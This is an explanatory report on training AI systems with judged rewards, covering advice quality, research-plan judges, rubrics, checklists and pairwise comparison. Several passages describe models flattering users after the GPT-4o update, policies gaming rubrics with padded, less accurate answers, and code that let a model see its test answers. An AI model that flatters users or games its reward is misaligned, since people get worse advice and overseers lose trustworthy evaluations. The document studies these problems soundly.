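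Using experts as raters solves only part of the problem. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the top-voted advice on Reddit. They also rated GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so they either didn't hold the flattery against it or liked its advice for other reasons.

Users' approval and professional opinion can also agree. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers invited 5,960 US adults to use either a basic chatbot or a more structured one to prepare for a medical appointment. Clinicians judged the structured conversations more comprehensive, and the people who used the structured chatbot more often felt prepared and satisfied. Preparing for an appointment seldom required telling people they were wrong, even in a thorough reply.

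### The GPT-4o update

Rewarding a model for approval can have harmful effects, as ChatGPT's users saw in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early diagnosis, and the company had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. In its first statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

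OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users liked it. Users' approval was part of both the reward and the test, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass. A developer who trains on recipients' ratings needs another measure of quality, kept out of the reward, to find out what the training has done.

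### Following advice to its outcome

The most direct alternative is to wait and see how people get on. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues did this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), a randomised trial for the UK government's AI Security Institute. A representative sample of 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes each. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% returned for a survey two to three weeks later.

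By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Straight after the conversation, this group had scored 0.09 lower than the control group on a combined measure of well-being. At the later survey the difference was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04), so there was no sign that the advice had helped more than a chat about hobbies.

Asked whether the advice had made them feel better, people who said they had followed it answered about one point more positively, on a five-point scale, than people who hadn't. The difference was just as large in the control group, who had talked about hobbies. Without that group, the advice would have looked very effective. Perhaps people who act on suggestions are more willing to change their lives, or just more likely to say that things went well. A developer who rewarded a model whenever a user followed its advice and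 felt better would be rewarding it partly for having that kind of user.

The result doesn't show that the advice was bad. General well-being is a poor measure of, say, whether somebody made the right decision about a pension. A single conversation may also not be enough to have a lasting effect, good or bad. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people who discussed emotional issues with an AI for a month ended up with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics, whereas a single session had no effect.

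Luettgau and colleagues also varied the instructions and information that GPT-4o received. Giving it people's questionnaire answers and personal details raised later well-being by 0.05, but telling it to be safer or more practical made no detectable difference. The 0.05 is an average over groups of about a thousand people, whereas a training reward has to rank several replies to one person, thousands of times. Trials like this one are therefore much better suited to testing whether a finished model helps people, or whether a quicker judge's scores predict how people fare after getting advice.

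### One decision, three scores

Suppose a policy writes two replies to the teacher from the earlier example, who has eight months' savings and an offer from a start-up. Reply A says that the teacher has clearly outgrown the classroom and should resign this week. Reply B works out how long the savings would last, asks about dependants, and suggests finding out how long the start-up can pay its staff and whether the school would grant a year's leave. The scores below are invented and out of ten.

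| Who scores it, and when | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher, at once | 9 | 6 |
| A counsellor with a rubric | 2 | 10 |
| The teacher a year later, if the start-up survives | 9 | 6 |
| The teacher a year later, if the start-up fails | 2 | 6 |

The teacher wanted encouragement and prefers A. The counsellor's rubric has five items worth two points each, and A earns points only for using the facts in the message. In this example, a teacher who gets B stays at the school and is fairly content whatever happens to the start-up.

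If the start-up has a 40% chance of surviving the year, A leads to an average score of 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.8, compared with 6 for B, so the counsellor is right that B is better on average. But two times in five, a developer who waits for the outcome will find that the teacher who resigned is delighted. Luck makes the outcomes vary so much that about 33 similar teachers would have to follow A before their average could be expected to fall two standard errors below 6. Each teacher also provides only one outcome score, for the reply they received.

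The counsellor can be wrong too. Suppose the teacher's message didn't mention that the job is making them ill. B still gets ten out of ten because it meets every item on the rubric, but another year at the school could seriously harm the teacher. The teacher's low rating of B might be the only sign that something is missing. Discarding recipients' ratings would remove the bias towards flattery, but it would also lose that information.

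### Some bad advice is easy to recognise

A judge that can't rank A and B reliably may still recognise a reply that no sensible adviser would give, such as one that tells the teacher to forge a reference. Luettgau and colleagues needed to detect harmful replies to protect the people in their trial. They asked clinicians, occupational coaches and relationship counsellors to grade replies for harm from 0 to 4, then trained a small model (eight billion parameters) on the grades. It separated safe replies (0 or 1) from harmful ones (3 or 4) with 96% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 70% when it had to give the exact grade. The first task was easier partly because it left out the borderline replies graded 2, but professionals are also most likely to differ on those. GPT-4o reached 93% on the first task without special training.

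A check like this works better as a safeguard than as the whole reward. During the trial, researchers reviewed the messages that the check had flagged and found that only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful, so nearly every reply would get the same score. False alarms would also outnumber correct ones. If the check were right 96% of the time on both harmful and harmless messages, then out of 100,000 messages it would catch 86 of the 90 harmful ones and flag about 4,000 harmless ones. False alarms do little harm in training if they fall at random, but if they cluster around a subject such as medication, the policy will learn to avoid that subject.

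Models can also recognise blatant flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, a model judge was highly reliable at distinguishing replies that explicitly endorsed a person's actions from replies that explicitly didn't, but less so at distinguishing implicit endorsement from neutrality. A developer could use such a judge to penalise a model in training for endorsing lies or forged signatures. Penalising all agreement would go too far, because people asking for advice are often right. On general advice questions, the preprint's human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time.

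## Judging research plans

Researchers can carry out a research plan, compare the result with a baseline and repeat the study if they doubt it. A judge of research plans can therefore be proved wrong, which rarely happens to a judge of advice. But carrying out plans is slow. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out 43 ideas, which took an average of 103 hours each. Training needs scores for thousands of plans, so a developer will usually have a judge read them instead. The reward then depends on how well the judge can tell, from the text alone, which plan would lead to better research.

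### A recipe built from published papers

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using a judge that read the plans but did not carry them out. Hiring experts to write thousands of tasks would have been too expensive, so the team extracted the tasks from published papers.

For each paper, the model Llama-4-Maverick wrote up to three candidate tasks. Each had a research goal, a draft rubric of 15 items, and a reference solution summarising what the paper's researchers did. A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, cut the rubrics to ten items and kept the best candidate. This gave 6,872 training goals from machine-learning papers, and separate sets from medical papers and from preprints in eight subjects.

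One goal is to find a way to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools. Some of its rubric items repeat constraints from the goal, such as the requirement that the system be fully automatic. Others come from the paper's solution, such as the requirement that the system have a way to decide when to stop revising.

The policy is a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, and it sees only the goal. The judge, a frozen copy of the policy, also sees the rubric and the reference solution. Goel and colleagues rely on this extra material, known as privileged information, to make judging a plan easier than writing one.

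For each rubric item, the judge finds the relevant part of the plan and lists any of seven general guidelines that it breaks. The guidelines require that part of the plan to:

- cover everything the item asks for
- be specific
- have no overlooked flaws
- give good reasons
- avoid wasting money or effort
- raise no ethical problems
- fit with the rest of the plan

An item counts as satisfied only if the judge lists no violations. The reward is

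reward = (satisfied items) / (all items) − (1 if the plan breaks the format, otherwise 0)

A plan that satisfies seven of the ten items earns 0.7, or −0.3 if it runs over 750 words. Goel and colleagues added the limit because plans grew much longer in early runs. A longer plan has more chances to touch on each item. The limit doesn't apply to the policy's thinking before it writes the plan. They also told the judge to list a plan's weaknesses before marking it, because models of this size were otherwise too lenient.

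### What the experts preferred

Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the trained and original models for 100 goals. Three experts compared the plans for each goal, and each had 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in total.

| Question | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the goal's requirements? | 77.1% |
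| Which is more sound? | 72.5% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less unnecessary complexity? | 36.4% |

This is good evidence that a judge that only reads plans can train a model to write plans experts prefer. But nobody carried out the plans, so the 73.4% reflects the experts' predictions from reading them and isn't evidence that the research would go better.

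The trained model lost on clarity and feasibility, which matter a lot to whoever has to do the work. The training judge probably contributed, since it rated the plans as increasingly efficient while Claude 4 Sonnet rated them as less efficient. In the earlier example of a study on later school starts, adding three more comparison groups and a survey of parents might satisfy more rubric items, but fewer schools would agree to take part.

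The experts' verdicts on individual goals were also noisy. All three agreed on 33 goals, preferring the trained model's plan on 31 and the original model's on two. If each expert had independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan on every goal, all three would have agreed on about 37. The experts shared a general preference for the trained model, but these figures provide no evidence that they agreed about which goals it had handled better. Tied scores may explain some of the cases where the three did not all agree.

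Goel and colleagues compared the experts' majority verdicts with those of a jury of three strong models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet). Agreement was better than chance but low, with a kappa of 0.297. That kappa would mean agreement on about 65% of goals if each model's plans had won half the time.

The evidence for other fields comes entirely from this jury. Its rubric scores showed relative improvements of 12–22%, and a model trained only on medical goals improved by 15% on machine-learning goals. That model had apparently learned some general planning habits, but the jury's scores can't show whether those habits lead to better research or only to higher ratings from language models.

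### Which parts of the recipe mattered

Goel and colleagues tested parts of the method on a smaller policy model, Qwen3-4B. Claude 4 Sonnet graded the resulting plans against both the rubrics and the general guidelines.

| Training | Rubric items satisfied |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Imitating the reference solutions | 3.4% |
| 4B judge, with drift penalty, 100 steps | 21.7% |
| 30B judge, with drift penalty, 200 steps | 23.3% |
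| 30B judge, no drift penalty, 200 steps | 29.7% |
| 30B judge, general guidelines only | 20.9% |
| 30B judge, goal-specific rubrics only | 19.8% |

Removing either set of criteria reduced performance by nine or ten points. Some loss was to be expected, because a policy trained on half of a marking scheme tends to do worse when marked on the whole scheme. The general guidelines alone, with no criteria specific to the goal, still produced about half of the full improvement.

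The comparison between judges is less informative. Goel and colleagues say the rise from 21.7% to 23.3% came from using a stronger 30B judge, but that run also lasted twice as long. Dropping the drift penalty made a much larger difference.

The reference solutions satisfied only 24.1% of the items, fewer than the best trained 4B model's plans did. This is despite the solutions being summaries of completed, published research, while the model's plans were untested. Goel and colleagues attribute the low score to Llama-4-Maverick's summaries, which they say were vague and left out important details. That is probably right, but it means the score depends heavily on how fully a plan is written up.

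Another weakness is that some rubric items can be inferred from the goal alone, so a policy can earn some of the credit for them by restating the goal. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a model to check for such items, and it flagged 31.29% of those for the machine-learning goals. The items are still useful, since the experts noticed that the original model often ignored stated constraints, but they barely test whether a policy can find a good method. PaperGym takes its questions from a paper's aims and background and its reference answers from the methods and experiments, which cut the share to 3.73%. The team also found that a model with 1.7 billion parameters couldn't grade its own plans well enough, so they gave it a judge with 4 billion. Their main results rely on model judges too.

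A rubric taken from one paper may also penalise a good plan that solves the problem differently. The experts rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan, which is some reassurance.

### Ideas before and after someone carries them out

Si and colleagues had 43 researchers carry out research ideas, which Goel and colleagues did not have the resources to do. Each researcher chose some topics and was randomly assigned an idea from among them, written either by a human expert or by an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models. The researchers could adjust details of the experiments but not the central method. They then wrote short papers, which 58 experts reviewed without knowing where the ideas had come from. Other experts had scored the same ideas before they were carried out.

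| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Expert readers rated the AI ideas clearly higher than the human ones on paper, but that lead disappeared once people had tried the ideas. The human ideas then scored slightly higher, though with only 43 ideas that difference could be due to chance. Scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, and this gap was statistically significant on all four measures. The expert readers had therefore overrated AI ideas relative to human ones, and this kind of consistent error doesn't average out in training.

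A training judge compares AI plans only with other AI plans, so it matters more whether the AI ideas that looked better also turned out better. Among the 24 AI ideas, the correlation between scores before and after the ideas were carried out was 0.17 for effectiveness, −0.09 overall and −0.32 for excitement. Under the normal model used earlier, a correlation of 0.17 means picking the better of two ideas about 55% of the time. With so few ideas, the true correlation for effectiveness could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Review scores are also noisy, which makes any real relationship look weaker. Reading a plan could still be a moderately useful way to judge it, but these results provide no evidence that it is.

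The reviewers' comments help explain the gap. Before the experiments, several reviewers praised ideas on the assumption that they would work. Afterwards, reviewers noticed missing baselines, poor choices of metric and heavy computing requirements. A careful judge could have caught some of the problems beforehand. One AI idea called for a dataset that doesn't exist, and another relied on two datasets that lacked the information it needed. Checking references, however, would not have shown that a method barely improved on a simple prompt.

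### How far researchers agree with each other

Human reviewers give developers a baseline for what to expect from a judge. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent each of 882 papers to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees made different acceptance decisions on 23.0% of the papers, compared with 35.1% if they had decided at random. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected about half (50.6%).

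The committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.59. Under the normal model, the committees would agree about which of two papers was better roughly 70% of the time. Individual reviewers agree less often, on 61.0% of pairs of papers submitted to the same conference, according to Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. All these reviewers could see finished experiments, which someone judging a research plan can't.

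Reviewers can also agree with each other and be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. They had run a similar experiment at the 2014 conference, and seven years later they checked how often the papers had been cited. The correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was only 0.05 among accepted papers and 0.22 among the rejected papers they could trace. Citations are a crude measure of quality, and the accepted papers had all scored fairly well, which would weaken any correlation. Still, the pattern suggests that reviewers are better at recognising weak work than at picking out the best. A judge with the same strengths would be most useful early in training, when many plans are still poor.

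Two studies from 2026 compare model judges with experts on proposals that nobody has carried out. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists compared AI-written proposals. Two experts gave the same verdict on overall quality 56.8% of the time. Chance agreement was below 50% because they could also answer "tie" or "both bad". The best of 14 model judges matched the experts 72.56% of the time, but on a different measure, so it didn't necessarily agree with experts more than they agreed with each other. The models had particular trouble judging feasibility, which was also where Goel and colleagues' trained model did worst.

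Bao and colleagues asked 6,749 scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers. None of three model judges reached a correlation above 0.35 with the ratings, partly because the models gave nearly everything a score slightly above the middle. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the ratings did better. In 69% of biology pairs, it chose the hypothesis that scientists found more novel. But the scientists preferred to adopt ideas that resembled their own, so a judge trained on their willingness to adopt an idea would probably learn that preference too.

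### Training a judge on results

A developer can instead train the judge on how experiments turned out. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from the same papers, removed the results from the methods' descriptions, and labelled each pair with the method that won on more benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and let it search older papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, it picked the winner 77% of the time.

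They also gave 45 difficult pairs to human experts, with five experts judging each pair. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). Because the difference is only seven pairs, the finding that the system beats experts is less secure than it looks from the percentages. The finding that experts struggle is more convincing, because even the best expert on each topic, chosen after the answers were known, averaged only 60.0%.

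Without this training, GPT-4.1 had some ability to predict results, but not enough to be a reliable judge. It scored about 52%. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the two methods in opposite orders, and counted conflicting answers as wrong, so a model that guessed at random each time would have scored 25%. Their claim that models without this training did no better than random guessing is therefore too harsh.

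In published papers, the new method usually beats the old ones, so a system could score well just by recognising which method is newer. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy was similar when the older method had won. The harder test used ideas that had never appeared online, taken from the 43-project study. The system picked the winner in 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%), which is encouraging but could be due to luck.

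Training on results also helped a much smaller model. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on pairs of methods from public leaderboards. It reached 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. They left out pairs with very similar results, so the model would probably do worse on plans of similar quality.

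Current models can predict some results without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, then ran the changes and compared the results with predictions. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt 82% of the time. Its predictions correlated at 0.70 with the actual changes in score, which under the normal model is enough to pick the better of two changes about 75% of the time.

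This was an easier task than judging a research plan. The models could see the exact changes to the code, and half the changes were meant to make the program worse. Eight sincere attempts at the same goal would differ much less. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. The actual results explained 94% of the variation in Opus 5.5's predictions for one task but only 39% for another, so a judge that works in one area may not work in another. The models showed no sign of favouring their own ideas, which is reassuring for anyone using a copy of the policy as the judge.

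If a program can carry out the plans, the developer may not need to predict their results. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turned a model's ideas into code, ran the experiments and used the results as the reward for training the model. Training raised the average result but not the best one, because the model converged on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement. In research, one excellent idea is often worth more than many decent ones. The measured results also had to be protected from cheating, because during development AI-written code repeatedly let the model under test see the words it was supposed to predict. This made its score meaningless until the researchers changed the test.

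### Research with no result to check

For some research questions, no experiment could give an answer in time. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines one such case, a proposal to have AI agents take over research into making AI systems safe, with each generation of agents helping to assess the next.

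The paper calls a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though they can't define exactly what makes it show one. The difficult cases are those "for which human judgement is systematically flawed", such as deciding what an experiment on a small, safe model implies about a far more capable one.

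Combining evidence is another difficulty. Suppose each of five safety tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it about three times in 10,000. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared false assumption makes all five miss it, the overall chance of missing it is at least 5%. So even if each test report is accurate, the overall conclusion could greatly understate the risk.

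Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval makes such errors harder to find, because the model learns to avoid the mistakes reviewers catch but not the ones they miss. AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would, which reviewers aren't used to looking for. Both problems can arise even if the agents aren't deceiving anyone. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose the errors, but an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

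This argument does not show how often such errors occur. The step about training is sound, but the claim that human judgement is systematically flawed is harder to test on the tasks that worry the team, because there are no results to compare the judgements with. The nearest evidence comes from tasks that have results. For example, the experts tended to overrate AI ideas before anyone had tried them.

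The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about much of this work. In the essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), Carlsmith separates research by how people can evaluate it. In some research, people try to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. In ordinary empirical science, researchers run experiments and interpret them, and other scientists can test the interpretation. In conceptual research, such as working out whether an argument about the motives of future AI systems is correct, people mostly judge the argument itself.

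Carlsmith is optimistic about evaluating measurable work and ordinary empirical work. Scientists have long experience of evaluating both, and AI companies have strong reasons to do it well because they need the same skills to make their models more capable. Automated empirical research could then help people find better ways to evaluate conceptual work.

The evidence from machine learning supports this optimism most strongly when someone runs the experiments. Experts could barely predict which of two methods would win, but they could find out by testing both. Reading a plan for an empirical study is a much weaker check than doing the study, even in ordinary science. Bowkis and colleagues would add that empirical safety research involves many small judgement calls, such as which behaviours to test for and how to interpret what a model did, so empirical and conceptual work may be less separate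 than the division suggests.

Most research plans combine these kinds of work. For the school study, a developer could pilot a few dozen plans on a small scale and see whether the judge had preferred the ones that went well. The pilots wouldn't show whether grades are the right thing to measure, since later starts might matter more for teenagers' health than for their grades.

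## Ways to make checking easier

A developer can sometimes make a task easier to check than to do by giving the judge an advantage over the policy. In the study of research plans, the judge had a rubric and a summary of what the original researchers had done. A developer can also ask the judge an easier question, give it tools or more computing time, or base the reward on the work of experts. Each of these takes extra resources, and much of the work falls to whoever prepares the material.

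### Give the judge a reference answer

The judge, but not the policy, can see a reference answer, which is a good response to the same prompt. A judge without information on how much notice a teacher must give can't tell whether advice gets it right unless the reference states the rule.

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models as judges on five sets of paired answers that people had already compared. The table shows how often, on average, the judges agreed with the people.

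| What the judge had | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A basic request to pick the better answer | 72.3% |
| A reference it had written itself | 73.3% |
| Detailed instructions, no reference | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o's reference, little guidance on using it | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o's reference, detailed instructions on using it | 79.1% |

Neither the stronger model's reference nor the detailed instructions helped much alone, but together they added almost seven points. A judge's own reference barely helped, presumably because it gave the judge little new information.

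Under the instructions, the judge had to check facts against the reference and discourage anything that went beyond it. This suits a short factual question, but in an essay on free buses, the judge would penalise a good argument that the reference's writer hadn't thought of.

The main drawback is that someone has to supply a good answer to every training prompt. If a stronger model writes those answers, the developer could just train the policy to imitate them. Shi and colleagues first trained two small models this way, then had each model judge its own outputs while it could see the reference answers. The second stage added an average of 20.2 points on one benchmark and 17.1 on another, both scored by models. The references accounted for 5.3 and 3.6 of those points, and self-judging without references accounted for the rest.

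### Give it a rubric written for the prompt

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned reference answers into rubrics. For each prompt, a model used the reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The essential criteria are that the answer uses the formula and recommends about 150. A judge that couldn't have worked out the safe dose can still see whether the answer contains it. But if the reference is wrong, the judge will reward answers that repeat the mistake.

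The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on conversations from HealthBench, the benchmark with physicians' criteria, and tested it on 1,000 others. GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, with a reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference | 35.9% |
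| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

A reference alone or a rubric alone added about eight points, and a rubric based on a reference added twelve. Some of the rubrics' advantage may come from their similarity to the test, since HealthBench also marks answers against rubrics.

A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", worked less well because it missed requirements specific to particular prompts. Showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark worked best, ahead of adding up weighted criteria. The weights seem to matter little. In a separate test, removing the labels that marked some criteria as more important raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%.

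### Split the check into yes-or-no items

Adding up separate items does have a statistical advantage, which Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, analyse in detail. Their judge answers one yes-or-no question at a time, and the reward is the share of items passed:

reward = (number of items the judge passes) / K

where K is the number of items. In their example, the response must consist of three bullet points, mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". A response that does only two of these things earns 2/3. By a strict standard it fails and should earn 0.

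The advantage is that averaging several verdicts reduces random error. If a judge says yes to an item with probability μ, the variance of that verdict is μ(1 − μ), which is never more than 1/4. If the judge's errors on the K items are independent, the variance of the average is

(1/K²) · [μ₁(1 − μ₁) + … + μ_K(1 − μ_K)] ≤ 1/(4K)

With eight items, the variance is at most 1/32, so the typical random error falls from as much as 0.5 to at most 0.18. But errors usually aren't fully independent. For example, a confident tone might persuade a judge to pass several items at once. If the verdicts on any two of K items have a correlation of c, the bound on the variance becomes (1/4) · [c + (1 − c)/K], which can't fall below c/4 however long the list is.

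The disadvantage is bias, because partial credit rewards incomplete answers. A longer list doesn't fix this, since an answer that meets 20 of 30 requirements still earns 2/3, even from a perfect judge.

Dash and colleagues measured one judge's accuracy on whole answers and on single items. When it assessed whole answers, it passed 47.7% of the correct ones and rejected 66.2% of the incorrect ones. When it assessed single items, it passed 87.3% of the items that the answer met and rejected 71.7% of the items that the answer didn't meet. The table applies these rates to the three-item example, assuming independent errors.

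| | Whole-answer verdict | Three-item checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward when all three are met | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Average reward when two are met | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Difference | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Typical random error | 0.49 | 0.20 |

The checklist gives the incomplete answer twice as much undeserved reward as the single verdict does. But training responds to differences in reward between outputs. With the checklist, the difference is about as large as the random error, while with the single verdict it is less than a third of the random error. Partial credit also lets a policy learn when all its attempts fail, as long as some fail by less than others. However, partial credit does harm when an answer misses the most important item, because advice that meets nine of ten requirements and overlooks the teacher's visa still earns 0.9.

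Checklists worked well in training. Command R7B was trained on the verdicts of a separate model, which judged its responses using checklists that another model had written. It was tested on IFEval, which contains instructions that a program can check, such as length limits and required words. Its score rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with a 20-billion-parameter judge and to 85.0% with a 120-billion-parameter one, though it never received the program's verdicts during training. Training on those verdicts instead raised the score to 88.9%.

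Splitting the check into a checklist helped only the weaker judge. With the 20-billion-parameter judge, whole-answer verdicts led to a score of 80.8%, 3.4 points below checklists. With the larger judge, whole-answer verdicts led to 85.6%, slightly above checklists. The quality of the checklist mattered at least as much as the judge. In shorter runs with the smaller judge, replacing checklists written by the untrained policy with ones from a stronger model raised the final score from 75.1% to 82.4%. Keeping the untrained policy's checklists and switching to the larger judge raised it to 81.0%.

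Splitting an answer into claims also makes it easy to miss what the answer leaves out. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) gave judges a reference and asked whether an answer was fully supported, partly supported or unsupported. An answer that omitted part of the reference counted as partly supported. On one set of questions, half the answers contained only half of what they should. Judges that listed the answer's claims and checked each one were 7 to 16 points less accurate than judges that assessed the answer as a whole. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers this way, because every claim in them was true. When it listed the reference's claims instead and looked for each one in the answer, it recognised 87%, using about 28% more text than a single overall judgement. The answers were artificial, and the second method was almost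 exactly the check that the labels required. But the same problem applies to essays, since a judge could verify every sentence of the free-bus essay without noticing that it ignores the largest study on the subject.

### Does a rubric only move the difficulty?

The main objection to rubrics and checklists is that somebody still has to know what makes an answer good. That person is now the rubric's author instead of the judge, and the reward covers only what the author could list.

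There are two good replies to the first part of the objection. One is that an expert can write one rubric for many outputs. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to a prompt at a time and scored them all with the same rubric. If an expert takes an hour to write a rubric and the prompt is used ten times in training, the rubric covers 160 answers, at less than 25 seconds of the expert's time per answer.

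The other reply is that the rubric's author may have seen a good answer, and it is easier to describe what makes an answer good than to produce one. When six models wrote rubrics without a reference answer, the resulting policies scored between 31.1% and 34.2% on HealthBench. For o3-mini, one of the six, the score rose from 32.4% without references to 35.9% with them. That gain of 3.5 points is slightly larger than the 3.1-point gap between the best and worst of the six models.

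The second part of the objection is much harder to answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained on rubrics beat its starting model when scored with the rubrics, but lost to it when strong judges compared their answers without the rubrics. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Checking the rubric items more accurately doesn't prevent this, because the damage occurs in qualities the items don't cover.

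*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for health questions. Using the sum of rubric items as the reward raised coverage by five points but lowered appropriateness, which the reward didn't include, by 28. The trained model's answers became four times as long. Its reply to a parent whose baby had a fever was more than 10,000 characters long and still failed both of the physicians' criteria.

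A rubric's author could add items that penalize padding and other faults, but it is hard to predict which faults a policy will develop. That may be why removing the pitfall criteria made no difference to the score in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes finding and repairing a rubric's defects before training. It also describes a method that randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so the policy never trains on the same list twice. Both should make a rubric harder to exploit, but neither can reward a quality that nobody has put into words. To reward such a quality, a developer needs a judge that looks at the whole output.

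### Ask which is better, not how good

A judge can often tell which of two essays is livelier without being able to explain why or give either a mark. Marking requires a fixed standard for what separates a seven from an eight, and *UniCreative* (2026) argues that creative writing has no such standard. If the judge's idea of a seven drifts between readings, the marks drift too. When the judge reads both essays together, the same drift affects both and mostly cancels out.

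Judges also often give different answers the same mark. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model marked pairs of answers from one to five. It gave the preferred answer a higher mark in 50.1% of pairs and an equal mark in 42.5%. A finer scale doesn't necessarily help. The judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) marked answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. In the same paper, GPT-5 nearly always chose one answer when asked directly which was better, and its choices revealed distinctions that the marks had hidden.

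Comparisons therefore remain useful when a policy becomes good. Eight essays may all deserve nine out of ten, but rewarding each for the share of comparisons it wins, as the fiction study did, still separates them. But comparisons also produce winners when the essays are equally good, and then the policy learns from noise. The average reward also stays the same however good the essays become, so it can't show whether the policy is improving.

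Comparing every pair in a group of G outputs takes G(G − 1)/2 comparisons, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the work.

| Outputs per prompt | Marks | Checklist of eight items | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 28 |
| 16 | 16 | 128 | 120 |
| 32 | 32 | 256 | 496 |

These figures count calls to the judge, and those for comparisons assume one overall criterion. Many judges favour whichever output they read first. Asking in both orders corrects for this but doubles the numbers in the last column. *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes that judges can also contradict themselves, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In a group of three, each output would then win once and all would earn the same reward.

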